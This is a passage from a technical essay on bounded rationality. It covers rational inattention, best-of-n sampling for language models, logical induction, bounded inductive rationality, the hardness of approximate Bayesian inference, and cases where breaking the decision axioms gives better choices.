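For example, a shop manager must either keep a price or raise it, depending on whether costs have gone up. The right decision is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, and $\beta$ is 0.2. If costs are equally likely to have gone up or not, the manager should use about 0.47 bits of attention and will decide correctly 88% of the time. If the chance that costs have gone up is below about 12%, the manager should ignore them and always keep the price.

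A manager with limited capacity to process information might seem to an outsider to be slow to react or to find it expensive to change prices. Sims found that limited capacity can play much the same role in economic models as a cost of adjustment. In *Rational inattention and monetary economics*, Sims writes that the approach shows promise as a unified explanation for some of the delays in economies and financial markets.

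### Drawing several options and keeping the best

An agent can also improve on its default by drawing $n$ options from it at random and keeping the best. Ortega and Braun liken this to drawing numbered balls from an urn and remembering the highest number. In their example, with numbers from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the agent should stop after about 35 draws.

With the three options worth 10, 8 and 0, the best of two draws averages 8.22 and the best of five averages 9.70. The best of ten averages 9.96, with nearly the same choice probabilities as $\beta=2$. Best-of-$n$ also uses information efficiently here, because five draws move the agent almost exactly one bit from its default, and no method could average more than 9.72 with one bit.

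Ortega and Braun therefore interpret $\beta$ as a measure of how many samples the agent draws. They prove that the gap between the two methods shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ and the number of samples increase together. But both methods end up always choosing the best option, so we can infer little from this about how they compare when the agent draws few samples.

The methods differ because best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking of the options. If the second-best option were worth 1 instead of 8, best-of-five would still choose it 13% of the time, while an agent following the formula with $\beta=0.5$ would choose it only 1% of the time. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that when there are very many options, best-of-$n$ multiplies each option's default probability by $nF^{n-1}$, where $F$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that option.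 This factor matches $e^{\beta U}$ exactly only if utility rises in proportion to the logarithm of $F$.

Developers use both methods with language models. The default is the model's own distribution over answers, and a reward score takes the place of utility. According to *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), many training methods maximise the average reward minus a penalty for relative entropy from the default. The paper multiplies the penalty by $\beta$ instead of dividing by it, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its default. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that best-of-$n$ comes close to the optimal distribution for long outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that drawing a random number of samples, from a Poisson distribution,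 also comes very close to the optimal distribution.

Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ moves a model at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ nats from its default, a figure researchers had often assumed was exact. This limit is accurate when the model rarely gives the same answer twice, but it can be far too high when there are few possible answers. For a thousand draws it gives 8.5 bits, but an agent choosing among three equally likely options can never use more than 1.58 bits. Once the agent has found the best option, further draws take time but use no more information.

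### Bits and processor steps

The main objection to the model is that the information in a choice may have little to do with the computation needed to make it. Suppose an agent faces Savage's bet on a digit of π, and its default gives all ten digits equal probability. Picking the right digit uses 3.3 bits whether the bet is on the first decimal or the billionth, but finding the billionth takes far more computation.

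*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) makes the objection precise. Its agent sees a signal and knows exactly what process produced it, but has no table of the signal's probability in each state of the world. Unless one action is best in every state, no efficient method always finds the best action, assuming $\mathrm{P}\neq\mathrm{PP}$, a standard conjecture that follows from $\mathrm{P}\neq\mathrm{NP}$. This holds even when the signal has only two possible values and so carries at most one bit. In the proof, the best action depends on whether more than half of all possible inputs to a certain logical formula make it true.

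In that proof, the hard decisions can be near-ties, where a mistake loses very little. But the problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. If $\mathrm{P}\neq\mathrm{NP}$, no efficient deterministic method can guarantee, after every signal, even slightly more than the agent could guarantee by ignoring the signal. The problem becomes easier if the agent only has to do well on average. When there are not too many possible signals, it can simulate the process repeatedly and count how often each signal appears in each state. Liu proves that this gives a nearly optimal choice with high probability, because misjudging rare signals has little effect on the average.

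In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) defend the model for choices among a very large number of options with no structure to guide the search. They compare this to looking for a long straw in a huge pile, where the agent can do little except pick straws at random and measure them. If a fraction $q$ of the options are good enough, the agent needs $1/q$ draws on average and the choice uses $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so bits measure computation in this setting.

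They also give a procedure that produces exactly the distribution $p^*$. The agent draws an option from its default, accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U-U_{\max})}$, where $U_{\max}$ is the highest utility available, and draws again if it rejects it. With the options worth 10, 8 and 0 and $\beta=0.5$, this takes 2.2 draws on average. The number of draws depends on how common good options are, not on how many options there are. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. With $\beta=50$, the agent would get an expected utility of 0.98 after about 99 draws on average, and it would need no more draws for a billion options with the same spread of utilities.

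The procedure requires the agent to know the highest utility available, or at least an upper limit. If the agent assumed a limit of 12 in the three-option case, it would need 2.7 times as many draws.

Even here, the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the number of draws. A choice that uses 10 bits takes about a thousand draws and one that uses 20 takes about a million, yet the model's penalty only doubles. A fixed penalty per bit therefore doesn't grow in proportion to the number of draws. It better suits a process in which each step halves the remaining options, as a well-chosen yes-or-no question does. Icard mentions this interpretation in connection with Matějka and McKay, whose penalty can represent the number of questions an agent has to ask.

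Another defence is that the agent does not have to know its own limits or calculate $p^*$. It simply searches until something interrupts it. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) argues that, to an outside observer, such an agent will appear to weigh utility against information. This avoids the regress of deciding how to decide, but the model then gives the agent no rule for when to stop. Ortega and colleagues concede that the exact relation between information limits and the usual measures of time and memory "is not known".

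### Where the model fits

The model makes testable predictions only if the researcher knows the default. If the default gives each option an equal chance, no value of $\beta$ fits an agent that chooses options worth 10, 8 and 0 with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, because it chooses 8 no more often than 0. But any set of nonzero probabilities is optimal under some default, so the researcher has to measure the default separately, as with the costs of thinking. The researcher could measure it by making the agent answer at once, and then check whether a single $\beta$ predicts the agent's choices when it has more time.

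The model works best when thinking consists mostly of generating options and each option takes about the same effort to evaluate, as when an agent draws several answers from a language model and scores them. It also suits decisions limited by how many facts an agent can take in. Icard notes that, under further assumptions, the information a strategy uses sets a lower limit on the memory it needs.

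The information-theoretic model is much less useful when evaluating a single option takes a long calculation. If a language model starts out giving yes and no equal probability, becoming certain of the answer uses one bit, whether it takes ten tokens of reasoning or ten thousand. A designer deciding how many tokens of reasoning the answer justifies therefore has to count tokens directly.

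## Beliefs about facts the agent has not had time to work out

To decide whether a calculation is worth running, an agent has to estimate the value of computation, which is an average over the possible results weighted by their probabilities. But if the agent already knows the program and its input, only one result is possible, and ordinary probability theory assigns it a probability of 1. An agent that followed the theory strictly would expect to learn nothing from the calculation and would never spend resources on it.

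### The gap in probability theory

The number 1,000,001 is not prime, because it equals 101 × 9,901, but most people would need some time to find this out, and until then it seems reasonable for them to be unsure. Probability theory does not allow this, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The rules of arithmetic imply that 1,000,001 is composite, so anyone who is certain of the rules must also be certain of that. Philosophers call the assumption that an agent is certain of everything its certain beliefs imply logical omniscience. This assumption rules out logical uncertainty, which is doubt about facts that the agent could work out but has not.

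One fix is to enforce the laws of probability only after the agent has proved that A implies B. This leaves open what the agent should believe before it has a proof, which is when it needs the probabilities. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that we cannot expect a limited agent's estimates to follow the laws exactly, because following them takes computation.

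The classic defence of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 30% to 1,000,001 being composite and will trade at that price. A bookmaker who has factored the number can pay the agent 30 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the number is composite, and the agent is certain to lose 70 cents. By this standard, an agent is irrational whenever a bookmaker knows some mathematics that the agent does not. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) keeps the betting test but limits how much computation the bookmaker can do.

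### A market in mathematical statements

The theory of logical induction treats an agent's beliefs as market prices. Each statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$ the agent sets a price $P_n(\varphi)$ for each statement $\varphi$ and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means the agent considers the statement 75% likely.

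A slow but reliable process outputs theorems, for example by listing every statement with a proof of at most $n$ characters. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, describes the agent's goal as predicting what this process will prove or disprove, well before it does.

Traders replace the bookmakers. A trader is a strategy that uses prices up to and including today's to choose how many shares of each statement to buy or sell. It must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to produce its orders for day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$. A trader can make money without working out which statements are true. If a statement costs 30 cents and its negation 50, buying one share of each costs 80 cents and pays $1 whichever is true.

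To measure a trader's success, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every world that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A world here is any assignment of true or false to all the statements. Let $T_i$ be the trades made on day $i$, including the cash paid or received, let $W(\cdot)$ be their value in world $W$, and let $\mathcal{W}_n$ be the set of worlds still possible on day $n$. The trader exploits the market if the set

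$$\left\{\,W\!\left(T_1+\cdots+T_n\right) : n\geq 1,\ W\in\mathcal{W}_n\right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader's possible losses are limited and its possible profits are not.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 20. Before then, the trader could be down by as much as $9.50, because its shares are worthless in some possible worlds. From day 20 on, each share is worth $1 in every remaining world, so the trader is ahead by 50 cents a share and can keep buying.

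The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A set of prices that meets it is called a logical inductor.

### How the prices are set

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can always compute such prices. In the simplest case, with one trader, the program looks for prices at which the trader would not trade. For example, if the trader buys below 70 cents, sells above 70 cents, and trades less the closer the price is to 70 cents, the right price is 70 cents. Orders for one statement may depend on the prices of others, so the program has to find all the prices together. If the orders change continuously as prices change, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. At those prices the trader may still buy at $1 or sell at $0, but it cannot profit from either.

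The program only approximates these prices. It tries candidates until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. The gains are at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, so they never add up to more than $1.

To deal with every efficient trader at once, the program combines them into one fund. It lists them by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit, and adds one more to the fund each day. Each trader appears in many copies, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the fund scales down any order that could lose more than the copy's budget. The copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ has a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, so all the copies together can lose at most $2. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited profits, and so would the fund, because the other copies could lose at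 most $2. But the program sets each day's prices to keep the fund's total gain from ever exceeding $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Requiring traders' orders to change continuously with price also handles statements about the prices themselves. For example, a share of the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. A trader that moves continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price, and the market can settle there.

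### What a logical inductor learns

The proof of each guarantee shows that if the prices lacked the guaranteed property, an efficient trader could exploit them. For example, the price of every statement must eventually settle. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader who never held more than one share could buy at 40 and sell at 60 again and again. In the limit, provable statements have a price of 1, disprovable ones 0, and the prices of undecidable ones obey the laws of probability.

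An agent with limited time needs good beliefs sooner than that. Suppose $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\ldots$ are all provable and an efficient program can write them down. Then

$$P_n(\varphi_n)\to 1$$

however long the proofs are. Imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes far longer on each new input. The statement that it will do so on input $n$ is easy to write down and very slow to check. A logical inductor eventually gives the $n$th statement a probability close to 1 by day $n$, although the program may not finish running until long afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

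When no efficient method can find a pattern in a sequence, the assigned probabilities follow the frequencies of its outcomes. If remote digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, the probability assigned to such a digit being 7 approaches 10%. An agent facing Savage's bet can use this probability to weigh guessing the digit against computing it.

Logical inductors are also well calibrated, in the sense that about 80% of the statements to which they assign a probability of about 80% are true, provided this proportion converges. It may not converge if, for example, statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit decides whether a whole block is true or false. The right probability for each statement is 50%, but the proportion of true statements so far will be far from 50% at the end of each block, because the latest block is about nine times as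 large as all the earlier ones combined.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, if it learned that more thinking would make it at least 95% sure of a statement, it would already give the statement a probability of at least 95%. Self-referential statements require some exceptions. An agent needs this kind of trust to act on the results of its own longer calculations.

### No deadline for good beliefs

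The program that computes these prices is far too slow to use. It searches for each day's prices by brute force, against a fund that keeps growing, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". It also cannot direct its computation to the one statement a decision depends on. It could supply the probabilities used to calculate the value of a computation, but it does not choose which computation to run.

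Making the program faster would not reveal when its prices had become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every threshold below 1, a day after which the theorem's price will stay above the threshold. Such a program would provide a way to test whether any statement of arithmetic is provable, and no such test exists. A theorem's price would stay above every threshold after the calculated day, but an unprovable statement would fail this check for some threshold because its price settles below 1.

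The criterion also places no constraint on any finite period. If someone replaced the first billion days of a logical inductor's prices with random numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, because prices violate the criterion only if a trader can make unlimited profits from them. *ARCHES* adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will take. A designer with a fixed budget needs such an estimate.

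Some other desirable properties are impossible for any program. For example, no computable method can have consistent beliefs in the limit and also approach certainty about every general claim, such as "every number has this property", whose cases it keeps checking without finding an exception. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) further studies what computable inductive logics cannot achieve.

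### The same test applied to choices

An agent needs more than good probabilities to make decisions. To compare its options, it has to ask what would happen if its program chose each of them. The program will choose only one, so the questions about the other options assume something provably false. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note that an agent cannot simply maximise expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities, for this sort of reason.

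Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two options. The safe one pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose. If it was going to choose the safe one, the other would pay 1, so it should switch, but if it was going to choose the other, that option would pay 0, so it should choose the safe one instead. No agent that chooses without randomness can therefore be perfectly rational here. Tossing a coin that the environment can't predict would avoid the contradiction, but the researchers do not think rationality should require randomness.

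The theory of bounded inductive rationality judges an agent only by the rewards it actually receives. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates that option's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It has a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two requirements.

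The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If $e_t$ is its estimate in round $t$ and $r_t$ its reward, then

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\leq 0$$

It must also give every hypothesis a fair trial. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it does this infinitely often, it must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the tests must have gone badly. With $h_t$ for the promised reward and $M$ for the set of test rounds, the record

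$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\leq T}(r_t-h_t)$$

must fall without limit over the rounds $T$ in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

Suppose that in each round the agent can either take a known payment $x_t$ or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and promises $x_t$. Taking the payment always yields the promised amount, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so testing this hypothesis improves its record and the agent must eventually stop rejecting it. The same is true for promises between 0.49 and 0.5.

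The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of $x_t$ and 0.5, and because it may not overestimate, it must earn that much too. It can do this only by betting when $x_t$ is below 0.5 and taking the payment when $x_t$ is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the payments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this earns 0.625 per round, while always betting or always taking the payment earns 0.5. By similar reasoning, the agent chooses the safe option almost every time in the problem that includes one.

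An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than it owns. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. All hypotheses also receive a small allowance, so that each can eventually bid again. In one scheme, hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(ni^2)$ in round $n$. Over a million rounds the allowances add up to about 24, so the agent can't have overestimated its rewards by more than that in total.

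The long run can be very long under this scheme. In those million rounds, the hundredth hypothesis receives only about 0.0014. If it wins no auctions, it will need about $10^{2171}$ rounds before it can bid 0.5.

The auction takes only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is unavoidable. Except in trivial cases, an agent that meets both requirements for all hypotheses within a time limit must itself exceed that limit. They also prove general versions of the results in the examples. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a given reward, it will earn at least that much on average in the long run. If an option's payoffs look random to the agent and have a known average, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that high.

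### Games between bounded agents

Other agents are often the hardest part of the environment to predict, because they may be predicting the agent in return. Oesterheld and colleagues consider two of their agents playing the same game repeatedly, each trying to maximise its reward in the current round. They prove that the pair can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves.

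In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes cooperation. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 1. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a payoff of 0.9 looks better than cooperating. A player can keep rejecting it only if it yields less than predicted when tested, which requires the other player to defect in many of the same rounds. If that happens, both players learn that defecting leaves them worse off. Fear of retaliation plays no part, because neither player considers future rounds. This differs from Neyman's theorem, in which players with limited memory care about their total payoff over all the rounds.

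The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. It is also consistent with the players defecting nearly all the time, so it is little help in predicting what two particular agents will do.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests another use for logical uncertainty in games. Some programs for the prisoner's dilemma read the opponent's code and cooperate if they can prove, within a fixed budget, that the opponent will cooperate. Such a program treats an almost finished proof the same as no proof. Logical induction would let it assign a probability to the opponent cooperating and revise it during the search.

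### One ideal, or separate norms for limited agents?

Logical induction began as an attempt to approximate an ideal, but it produced a standard that a computable agent can fully meet. In *What does it mean to apply decision theory?* (2020), Abram Demski, who also worked on bounded inductive rationality, asks what this means for the classical theory. A result like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can be read as a set of rules to follow, or as an idealised model like the physicist's perfect heat engine, which nobody can build but which sets a limit on real engines. Demski accepts that the second reading has been productive but wants principles that limited agents can follow.

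Part of the argument is that an unreachable ideal gives little guidance. An agent can't measure how far it is from the best choice without computing the best choice. Checking its beliefs for consistency may reveal a conflict without showing which belief to change. Suppose an agent values a prospect at 4.2, then splits it into two parts and values them at 1.1 and 3.4, for a total of 4.5. Most people would trust the more detailed estimate and revise 4.2 to 4.5, but the axioms don't require this.

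Demski also argues that a good theory of approximation can make the original ideal less important. For example, the prior that inspired logical induction now matters less than the account of how beliefs improve over time. Similarly, computer scientists call a sorting algorithm optimal by a standard that real algorithms meet. Probabilities are an exception, because a limited agent still has to weigh possible outcomes against each other, and probabilities remain useful for that.

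Defenders of the ideal can reply that reasoners can aim for it even if none can reach it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reflective adult checks more beliefs for consistency than a young child does, and it seems fair to call the adult more rational. Critics answer that an agent with all its conclusions immediately available may not be reasoning at all, so it is unclear what a real reasoner would be imitating.

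Bounded optimality takes a middle position, since it judges programs by their expected utility but doesn't require them to compute it. Oesterheld and colleagues object that the designer who chooses the program may face the same paradoxes if the environment can predict that choice. They concede that their own agents, which are easier to construct, behave reasonably only in the limit. Neither approach yet gives an agent that must act soon a rule that is both feasible to compute and guaranteed to work.

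*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) keeps the ideal of exact calculation and treats an AI predictor's answers as approximations to the probabilities that exact calculation from its data would give. If the error is at most 0.05 and the predictor answers 0.70, the exact probability lies between 0.65 and 0.75. The paper assumes that such a bound holds with high probability and that more computation makes it tighter. This provides a standard for judging the predictor's answers after a finite time, but only to the extent that someone can establish the size of the error.

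## When a closer approximation does not give a better choice

If no agent can be perfectly rational, trying to get as close as possible is not always good advice. Getting closer can take an impossible amount of computation, and an agent that gets closer does not always make better choices.

### When approximate answers are also hard

An agent often has to calculate a probability from a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each variable depends on a few others. The exact calculation is NP-hard in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (1993) that approximating the answer is NP-hard too.

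Suppose a logical formula has $n$ true-or-false variables. Deciding whether any assignment of values makes the formula true is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Suppose also that a separate fair coin sets each variable, and that there is one extra fair coin. An alarm rings if the extra coin lands heads and the formula is true, or if the extra coin lands tails and all the other coins land heads. The agent hears the alarm and wants the probability that the extra coin landed heads. If $k$ assignments make the formula true, this probability is $k/(k+1)$, which is 0 if $k$ is 0 and at least one half otherwise. An agent that could always estimate it to within 0.2 could therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

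Simulating the coins does not get around this. If the formula has 50 variables and only one assignment makes it true, the alarm rings about once in $10^{15}$ simulations.

Psychologists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner often say that the brain only approximates the calculations. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) prove that the intractable calculations in such models cannot be approximated efficiently either. They argue that calling a calculation approximate does not make it feasible, but they do not deny that brains may use the kinds of algorithm these psychologists describe.

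Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that even exact calculation is tractable when the problem is restricted to networks with low tree-width and few possible values for each variable. Tree-width measures how far a network's connections are from forming a tree, which has a width of 1. For 100 two-valued variables and a width of 5, the standard method takes on the order of $100\times2^6=6{,}400$ steps, while checking every combination would take about $10^{30}$.

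Other restrictions make approximation easier. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, point out that their hardness result applies to networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They give a randomised algorithm that is fast when a network has no such probabilities and the agent has observed only a few variables. The alarm network does have such probabilities, because the coins completely determine whether the alarm rings.

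Liu proved that even good results on average are infeasible to guarantee for an agent that learns from a signal, if the number of possible signal values can grow exponentially. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the right action gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one 2. An agent that ignores the signal averages 6, which is 60% of what it would get if it always knew the state. In that case, no efficient deterministic method can guarantee more than 60% of the best possible average for every process that might produce the signal.

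### Which assumptions still stand

These results rule out fast methods only under assumptions that remain unproved. Dagum and Luby's result, which rules out fast deterministic approximation, assumes that P ≠ NP, as do the results on the hardness of metareasoning. Liu's result about averages assumes that BPP ≠ SZK, which implies that some problems with a certain kind of interactive proof have no fast randomised algorithm. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

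A stronger assumption has turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas made of three-variable clauses. It said that, for some $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-generated algorithms that refute it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

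$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the running time still grows far faster than any polynomial.

Results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true, but they need new proofs. For example, Kwisthout's *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* used it to argue that several kinds of approximation to the most probable explanation of some evidence are infeasible in networks with high tree-width.

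*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many such results survive in a slightly weaker form under an older conjecture from 1990. For example, the refuted hypothesis implied that finding the shortest route through $n$ points on a plane takes at least about $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ steps for some $c>0$. The older conjecture still rules out running times of $2^{n^a}$ for any fixed $a<1/2$, such as $2^{n^{0.49}}$.

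The new algorithms will not speed up any real agent. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every assignment unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the type it studies would gain anything on general 3-SAT with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

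### Correcting one fault at a time

An agent's choices may get worse as it moves closer to the ideal. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for an optimum, meeting more of the others may reduce welfare. For example, a polluting monopoly produces too little, because that keeps its price high, and ignores the harm from its pollution. Breaking it up raises output, but pollution rises too, and people may end up worse off.

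The same can happen inside an agent. Suppose an agent can accept or refuse projects that cost 50 and pay 100 if they succeed. It should accept a project if the chance of success is above 50%. This agent overestimates every chance by 20 percentage points, but is also too cautious and accepts only projects it rates above 70%. The two faults cancel, so it makes every decision correctly. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it earns 12.5 on average per project offered.

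If a designer removes the excess caution, the agent accepts projects with a true chance of success of only 30% and earns 10.5. If the designer corrects the estimates instead, the agent refuses good projects and also earns 10.5. Either correction brings the agent closer to perfect rationality but lowers its earnings by 16%.

The same problem arises with beliefs. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel asks why people who cannot have fully coherent beliefs should try to be less incoherent. Part of the answer is that moving beliefs straight towards the nearest coherent ones makes them more accurate, whatever the truth is. Other ways of making beliefs more coherent may not make them more accurate.

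Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.3 and no rain a probability of 0.5. The two should add up to 1. The table shows three ways to repair them and the resulting error, which is the sum of the squared distances between the beliefs and the truth. The last column assumes the real chance of rain is 30%.

| Belief in rain, no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry | Average error |
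|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5 (original) | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 0.4, 0.6 (nearest coherent beliefs) | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Moving to the nearest coherent beliefs reduces the error whether or not it rains. Changing the belief in rain to 0.5 also makes the agent perfectly coherent, but its average error rises because it gave up its correct belief. Its choices can get worse too. When offered a 45-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains, the original agent refuses, but the agent with the 0.5 belief buys it and loses 15 cents on average.

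Second-best arguments show that the value of correcting one fault depends on the faults that remain, not that improvements are usually harmful. Bounded optimality allows for this because it compares the expected results of whole programs instead of counting how many conditions of the ideal each one meets. A designer who improves an agent's probability estimates should therefore retest the whole agent, including any safety margins chosen to suit the old estimates.

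### Breaking the axioms to do better

Icard distinguishes two conceptions of rationality that the classical theory tends to conflate. The first requires an agent's preferences to be coherent, as specified by von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the second requires the agent to act in whatever way is best for it. A perfectly rational agent meets both standards. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) proves that an agent with limited time may have to violate the first standard to do reasonably well by the second.

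Camara's agent faces $n$ decisions at once, such as how much to invest in each of $n$ companies. It chooses one lottery for each decision, and the menu lets it combine them in any way. The agent has an objective $\bar u$, which depends on all $n$ payoffs together. A program is fast if its running time is at most polynomial in the length of the menu's description. It satisfies the axioms if its choices always maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function, which need not be $\bar u$. Its approximation ratio is the largest $r$ for which its choice $c(M)$ satisfies

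$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar u(c(M))\right]\geq r\max_{X\in M}\mathbb{E}\left[\bar u(X)\right]$$

for every menu $M$ of $n$ decisions.

The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. This means that no program can solve 3-SAT in polynomial time even if, for each length of input, someone gives it a polynomial-length crib sheet prepared with unlimited computation. Under this assumption, there are objectives for which both of the following are true:

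- The approximation ratio of any fast program that satisfies the axioms falls to zero as $n$ grows.
- Some fast program that violates the axioms has a ratio of at least one half for every $n$.

One such objective is the square root of the total payoff. Suppose there are 100 equally likely states of the world and 98 decisions, each with two options. For decision $i$, the "spread" option pays 1 only in state $i$, and the "bunched" option pays 1 only in states 99 and 100. For any one decision considered alone, the bunched option is better because it pays 2% of the time instead of 1%. But if the agent always takes it, all 98 payoffs fall in the same two states, and the objective averages only $0.02\times\sqrt{98}\approx0.20$.

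A greedy program does much better. It makes the decisions one at a time, taking account of its earlier choices and assuming that all later ones will yield nothing. It chooses the bunched option for the first decision. For the next, another bunched option would add $0.02\times(\sqrt2-1)\approx0.008$, while the spread option would add 0.01. It therefore chooses the spread option from then on and averages 0.99, the best possible result for this menu. With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 states, the greedy program would average nearly 1, compared with 0.02 for always choosing the bunched option.

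A program that satisfies the axioms could in principle maximise the square root exactly, but not quickly. Camara explains the difficulty with a related objective, the largest single payoff. In this example, each decision makes one variable of a formula true or false, and each state of the world corresponds to one clause. An option pays 1 in the states whose clauses it makes true. The best set of choices makes as many clauses true as possible, and finding it is NP-hard even if each clause has only two variables. A fast program that satisfies the axioms must treat a large group of decisions as if their payoffs had separate values that add up. Camara builds the bad menu from such a group.

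The greedy program violates the continuity axiom, which requires some mixture of a better and a worse gamble to be exactly as good as one in between. No improvement in a later decision can make up for even a slightly worse first choice. Camara also shows how to improve on any fast program that satisfies the axioms when the objective is of this kind. The agent runs both that program and the greedy one and takes the choice with the higher expected value. The combined program never does worse than the original and always gets at least half of the best possible value.

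One objection is that the theorem concerns the worst menus, which an agent may rarely face. In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara replies with the example of an algorithm that takes one minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. A sensible agent would stop the algorithm after a minute and, if there was no answer yet, settle for a worse option. This agent is fast and nearly always right, but it violates the axioms, which make no exception for hard problems. So the objection is to the axioms. The theorem still does not show how much an agent would lose on the menus it faces. It also does not apply if the objective is the sum of separate values for each decision, since the agent can then make each decision separately without losing anything.

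One of Camara's theorems, which describes the utility functions that a fast agent can maximise in general, rests on an assumption that was refuted in October 2026. It assumes a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in which 3-SAT has no subexponential-time algorithm, even with a crib sheet for each input length. The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in subexponential time without a crib sheet, so they refute this version too. A narrower theorem is unaffected because it assumes only P ≠ NP. It implies that a fast investor who cares only about total income must either be neutral towards risk or violate the axioms.

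### Searching deeper and choosing worse

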